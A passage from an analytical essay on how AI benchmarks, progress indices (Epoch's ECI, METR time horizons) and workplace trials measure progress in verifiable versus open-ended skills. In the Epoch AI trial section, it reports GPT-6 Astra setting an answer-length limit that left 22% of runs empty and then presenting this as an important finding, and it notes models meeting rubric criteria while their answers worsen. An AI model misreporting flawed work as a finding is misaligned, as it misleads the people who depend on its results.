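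| Model and test | No training | Everything stated at the start | Revealed in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (4B), competition problems over several messages | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Small model (4B), repairs with a simulated user | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Larger model (27B), competition problems over several messages | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Larger model (27B), repairs with a simulated user | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |

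Ordinary coding practice helped the small model work with users. It did almost nothing for the larger model on the competition problems and may have harmed it on the repairs, though there were only 109 repair tasks, so chance could explain the drop. Practice in conversation helped both models. This suggests that training on checkable tasks can improve part of what people call judgment, if the tasks require it. But the users were simulated and the models were still writing code, so the result may not extend to advice about a job or a marriage.

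In *Writing-RL*, training models to write long texts also made them better at reasoning about long documents. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-scored questions worked better than training on either alone. Companies may therefore be able to improve softer skills without giving up much mathematical ability.

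### Where self-improvement loops exist

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the same issue across whole fields in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They surveyed 45 AI systems that learn from their own failures by changing their training data, supporting software or weights, then start again from the improved version. They counted 55 of these loops in 22 domains and placed each domain on a five-level scale by how its main practical benchmark checks the work.

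| Rung | How the benchmark checks the work | Domains | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or matching an exact answer | 9, including software engineering and olympiad mathematics | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation | 2, engineering design and interactive environments such as games | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2, machine-learning research and single-cell genomics | 2 |
| 4 | Using a physical instrument | 3, including robotics and materials science | 1 |
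| 5 | Expert opinion, with no right answer | 6, including law, history and economics | 1 |

The rank correlation between a domain's rung and its number of loops was −0.75. Loops were also more common where models were already capable, with a correlation of 0.64 across the 17 domains with a usable capability score. When Tan and colleagues held capability fixed, the correlation with the rung remained strong, at −0.67. When they held the rung fixed, the correlation with capability fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement happens.

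With 17 domains, the data can't really separate the effect of the rung from that of capability. The 95% interval for the strength of the link runs from about 0.26 to 0.87 for the rung and from −0.06 to 0.77 for capability, so more than half of each interval overlaps the other. Capability is also hard to compare across these domains because the software engineering score comes from Claude Opus 5, while those for history, philosophy, economics and health come from GPT-4o's answers to multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues report that models score 35 to 83 points lower on tests of practical work than on exam-style tests. Measuring capability poorly makes it look less important than it is.

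More precise data would still not establish the cause. In coding, for example, commercial demand funds both automatic tests and self-improving systems. The survey also counted only systems with a reported score on a named benchmark, so a field with few benchmarks could hardly have many loops. It counted what researchers had built and published, not how much models improved. If a domain has no loops, they may fail there, or nobody may have tried them. Creative writing was not among the 22 domains. The experiments that changed the judge and kept the skill the same are much smaller, but they are better evidence of cause.

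### Benchmarks as training material

Karpathy lost trust in benchmarks because developers can easily train on similar tasks. In a January 2026 note, METR made the same point about any task a machine can grade, since any such task can become a training environment. AI companies train heavily on these tasks, so a gradable test will tend to overstate how well models do in real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones the companies train on. The note was about software tasks, but the same problem arises in advice and writing when machines grade them using rubrics or reward models.

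HealthBench became training material within months of its release. In their smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when the reward was based on the physicians' rubrics, and about the same when it was based on rubrics written by a model. A rise in HealthBench scores since then could therefore mean that models give better health advice, or that developers have trained them to meet criteria like those in the test. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that models can learn to meet such criteria while their answers get worse.

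Tests with human judges are slower to turn into training material because people can't mark 100,000 drafts overnight. But a reward model can learn from each published vote, as Jia and colleagues' reward model did from Alibaba's preference data. A writing test would stay informative for longer if its organizers kept the votes private and regularly brought in new judges.

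## What progress indices leave out, and how they compare with real work

A single benchmark rarely tracks AI's progress for long, because developers train on popular benchmarks and the best models soon get nearly everything right. Several organizations therefore combine many benchmarks into one index. Forecasters often treat such an index as a measure of AI's general progress, but it can reflect only the skills its benchmarks test.

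### How the ECI turns many tests into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score follows the logistic curve described earlier, with the slope added:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI concedes that describing a model's capability with a single number is an oversimplification.

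A benchmark's slope determines how much it counts. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If both tests were equally noisy, a mid-range score on ARC-AGI would carry about seven times as much weight as one on WeirdML ((0.21 / 0.08)² ≈ 7).

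This weighting gives less influence to tests of skills that lag. A benchmark gets a steep slope when its scores rise quickly as models improve on the other tests. If models had barely improved at writing, a writing test would get a shallow slope and have little influence on the index.

The ECI includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index has separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for writing or advice. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the model with several abilities instead of one and found four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Such an analysis can find only abilities its benchmarks test, so it doesn't show that writing improves along with any of the four.

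A progress index can miss large changes in skills that its benchmarks don't test. Suppose an index uses ten benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and none of them tests writing. An old model scores 50% on each, so its index is 150. A new model scores 73% on each, so its index is 160. The new model's index would be 160 whether its writing was no better than the old model's or far better.

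Replacing one of the ten tests with a writing test would change the index little. If the writing score stayed at 50% while the other nine rose to 73%, the index would still rise from 150 to 159. If only the writing score rose to 73%, the index would reach 151.

A separate writing index would not necessarily reveal a lag either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives the model an overall ECI of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means GPT-6 Astra does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch AI would expect from a model with an overall ECI of 170. These scores therefore compare models with one another and don't show whether mathematics has advanced faster than software engineering. If every model had improved at writing at half the usual speed, a writing index built the same way would still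 rise as fast as the overall one.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's own capability index and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

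### Why relative writing ratings don't fit

Epoch AI includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1 in the ECI, so it leaves out Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena. The same rule excludes ratings from Arena's creative-writing board, Hemingway-bench and the main EQ-Bench ranking, which are among the best-known records of AI writing.

Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark met the requirement until it switched from scores out of 10 to relative ratings. Epoch AI explains that combining the two would mix up changes in the group of models with changes in their ability. It therefore froze its data at the last leaderboard with scores out of 10, which was published on August 8, 2025 and covered 50 models.

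Epoch AI objected to the scale, not to measuring writing. But the new ratings are more sensitive, so the same change that improved the test made it no longer useful for the index. The frozen scores don't cover the writing of any model released since.

Pairwise comparisons can produce absolute scores instead of relative ratings. GDPval, for example, compares models' work with professionals' work and reports a percentage. A writing benchmark could do the same by always using the same human stories and panel of judges. A model that won 30% of its comparisons would score 0.30, whichever other models took the test.

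Epoch AI also prefers widely used benchmarks, which further disadvantages hard-to-check skills if Wei is right that tests of them have difficulty becoming popular.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, the time a person needs for a task. In the method behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people complete a set of tasks and METR records or estimates how long each takes. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the form

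chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

Timothy Lee lists a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newsroom America puts the doubling time at about four months.

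The newest estimates are very uncertain because the best models solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimates for o1 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling every 3.4 months, but the doubling time would be 4.8 months if the figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it were 66 hours.

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained software tasks that are easy to verify. The rapid doubling is therefore good evidence of progress on that kind of work, but little evidence of progress in writing or advice. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, along with the tests of judgment described earlier.

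Changing the task set can also change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, compared the two versions on seven models. One doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A four-month doubling time on the old version would become about 3.3 months on the new one, without any change in the models.

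### How narrow the evidence is

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the forecast without strong assumptions. Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon.

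Much of the evidence also came from one source, METR, whose time horizons made up 52 of the 71 quantitative findings (73%). That percentage somewhat overstates METR's dominance, because Costa records two horizons, 50% and 80%, for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would leave 26 METR findings out of 45, or 58%. The double counting also means the record contains less evidence than it seems to, since both horizons come from the same model's attempts at the same tasks.

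The audit covers a sample that Costa selected to study computing power and capability, so it naturally includes many METR results. It still shows how easily a forecast about AI in general can become one about software tasks. Only four of the 71 findings came from field experiments.

The choice of scale also affects how fast progress appears. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and the newer MMLU-Pro. Measured in log-odds, gains were about the same size on both tests, but in percentage points they were 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro. Joining the two records in percentage points could therefore make a change of test look like faster progress.

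Artificial Analysis, which released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026, also runs broader tests of professional work. Its *All evaluations* includes a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three judges mark each piece of work against a rubric. Work containing a significant invented fact gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Rubric scores like these fall between 0 and 1, so they could go into an index.

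Tests of real work may still give very different impressions depending on how they are scored. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work through thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files from projects lasting several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on just 3% of tasks. If each task had 20 criteria and a model had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would also meet all of them on only about 3% of tasks. An index based on the share of criteria met would score that hypothetical model at 84%, even though a client who needed everything right would find only 3% of its work acceptable.

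Testers also know much less about building such benchmarks than developers know about raising scores on them. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) says the difficult part is knowing which score is worth improving.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Even an accurate benchmark can give the wrong impression of how well a model will do in a particular workplace. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that a model will do worse at work than on a benchmark when an organization mostly uses it for the tasks it handles worst. Suppose a model fails 10% of well-defined tasks and 50% of open-ended ones. It will fail 14% of the time on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are well-defined, but 34% of the time in an office where 60% of the work is open-ended.

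Epoch AI tested this difference on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six leading models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would have. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

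*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. Only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand over the task. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

The failures included errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still put too much information into a chart that a human designer had kept simple. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

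In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee. This is consistent with the index, because no point on its scale corresponds to a competent employee, so the highest-scoring model can still produce work that its users have to redo.

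The tests support the claim that models are weaker at open-ended work, but they don't show that models have improved more slowly at it, since all the models tested were recent. The fixed standard also hides improvement that falls short of it. METR's standard had the same effect when its staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. Epoch AI lowers the score further by removing tasks that models can do. It dropped a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Adding one solved task back would raise an average score of 65% to about 68%.

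AI has made clear gains on other human-judged tests of work, so a skill that needs human judges can improve quickly. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI work on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, with work by paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The odds of success rose about sevenfold, partly because of better supporting software.

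However, freelance projects come with a brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index, GDPval and a third benchmark, and found the tasks too self-contained to show whether AI could take over a whole job. They still expect AI that does better on these benchmarks to be more useful in practice.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI's workplace figures cover tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In seven months, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. The odds of solving a problem in SWE-bench Verified rose almost tenfold in the eight months to July 2026, so the coding benchmark may overstate how quickly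 agents are improving at real technical work.

The success rates vary widely by type of task. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

| Work given to agents | Success rate | How people might discover a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | A missed fault causes trouble later |
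| Answering technical questions | 72% | Someone checks the answer or acts on it |
| Launching training runs | 35% | The run doesn't start, or crashes |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | The environment breaks or gives wrong results |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | Tests fail, or the service is slow or crashes |

Code is at the bottom of this table, but it should be near the top if ease of checking determined what AI does well. The broader categories mentioned earlier follow a similar order. TechRadar puts analysis at 58%, between communication and research infrastructure.

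Part of this pattern may arise because people notice some failures more easily than others. Suppose agents actually succeed at 60% of both coding tasks and technical questions. If staff notice every coding failure but only half of the wrong answers, the recorded success rates will be 60% and 80%. TechRadar notes that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Coding could therefore look worse in workplace records because it is easier to check, even though easy checking also makes it easier to train AI to code.

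The tasks also differ in how much an agent has to know about the company. Code for serving models must work with a large private system, which is very different from repairing a bug in a public project with tests already prepared. But Epoch AI's agents did relatively well at coding when they built small, well-specified tools. Together, the two records suggest that models do best when a task is clear and self-contained, whether the result is a program or a message. This explanation fits the order of OpenAI's success rates better than ease of checking does, though OpenAI's categories may also contain tasks of different lengths.

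These breakdowns compare types of work over a single period, so they don't show which type improved most. OpenAI's interviews provide a little evidence on judgment. Researchers on the early training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said people came up with all of its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Others still thought agents lacked research taste, and those working on later training and on safety credited people with every idea for both models.

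An agent can also be valuable without finishing tasks on its own. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024.

### Naam's case against the headline charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks and popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares workplace records from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the ECI. The estimates use the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points.

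At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. Naam attributes the difference partly to selection, because tests that can be graded automatically tend to use tidy tasks. If that is right, even progress in AI research and coding looks faster than it is.

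Some of the gap comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who may be new to the project, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gaps to about 3 and 4. Converting from the ECI adds more uncertainty, because a 20-point rise makes the horizon 16 times as long if each doubling takes five points, but only 10 times as long if it takes six.

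Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also shortens the horizon considerably. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The fit places each rate at the middle of its time range on a doubling scale, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. Extending the curve to 80% gives about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure. OpenAI's agents therefore complete many long tasks but also fail at many short ones, and the 80% horizon alone doesn't show their success on the long tasks.

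Naam also argues that the real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A possible reply, based on OpenAI's own caution about its data, is that researchers may change which tasks they delegate as models improve. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and 80% of the tasks they receive are routine. Their overall success rate is 50%. Later they succeed at 75% of routine tasks and 25% of difficult ones, but researchers now trust them with harder work, so only 30% of their tasks are routine. The overall rate falls to 40%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task. A shift toward easier tasks would raise the overall rate, and could explain part of the rise that OpenAI reports.

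The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents in every category of research work in 2026. The mix of tasks therefore probably changed, but the article doesn't show in which direction.

If Naam is even partly right, any lag in writing is smaller than the indices suggest, because the skills that seem to be pulling ahead have improved less in practice than on tests. But Naam's evidence comes from AI companies' research work, so it can't show whether, or by how much, mathematics benchmarks exaggerate progress.

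### Four causes of a failed task

An agent's success rate on real tasks doesn't distinguish between four possible reasons for failure. The agent may lack the skill, or it may lack information that an employee would have. It may be able to do the task but not reliably, or the researcher may have given it only the problems that were too difficult for everyone else.

Repeating each task would separate unreliability from the other causes. An agent with a 50% success rate might always succeed at half of its tasks, or it might have an even chance at every task. If it made two independent attempts at each task, it would still complete only half of them in the first case, but would complete about 75% at least once in the second. Epoch AI allowed one attempt per task, so its results don't distinguish between these cases.

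It is harder to give models and workers the same information. Epoch AI gave models roughly what a new employee would receive, but a new employee can ask a colleague what the work is for. Giving a capable outsider the same files and forbidding questions would show how much of the models' shortfall comes from being unable to ask. Models did worse on GDPval when given less context, which suggests that context matters.

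A fixed set of tasks would remove the effect of changes in delegation. OpenAI has records from successive months, and its categories include communication as well as code. It could save a sample of each category from March, with the files and instructions, and run every later model on it. People who didn't know which model did the work could then mark the results. This would compare progress in communication with progress in coding on work that people needed done.
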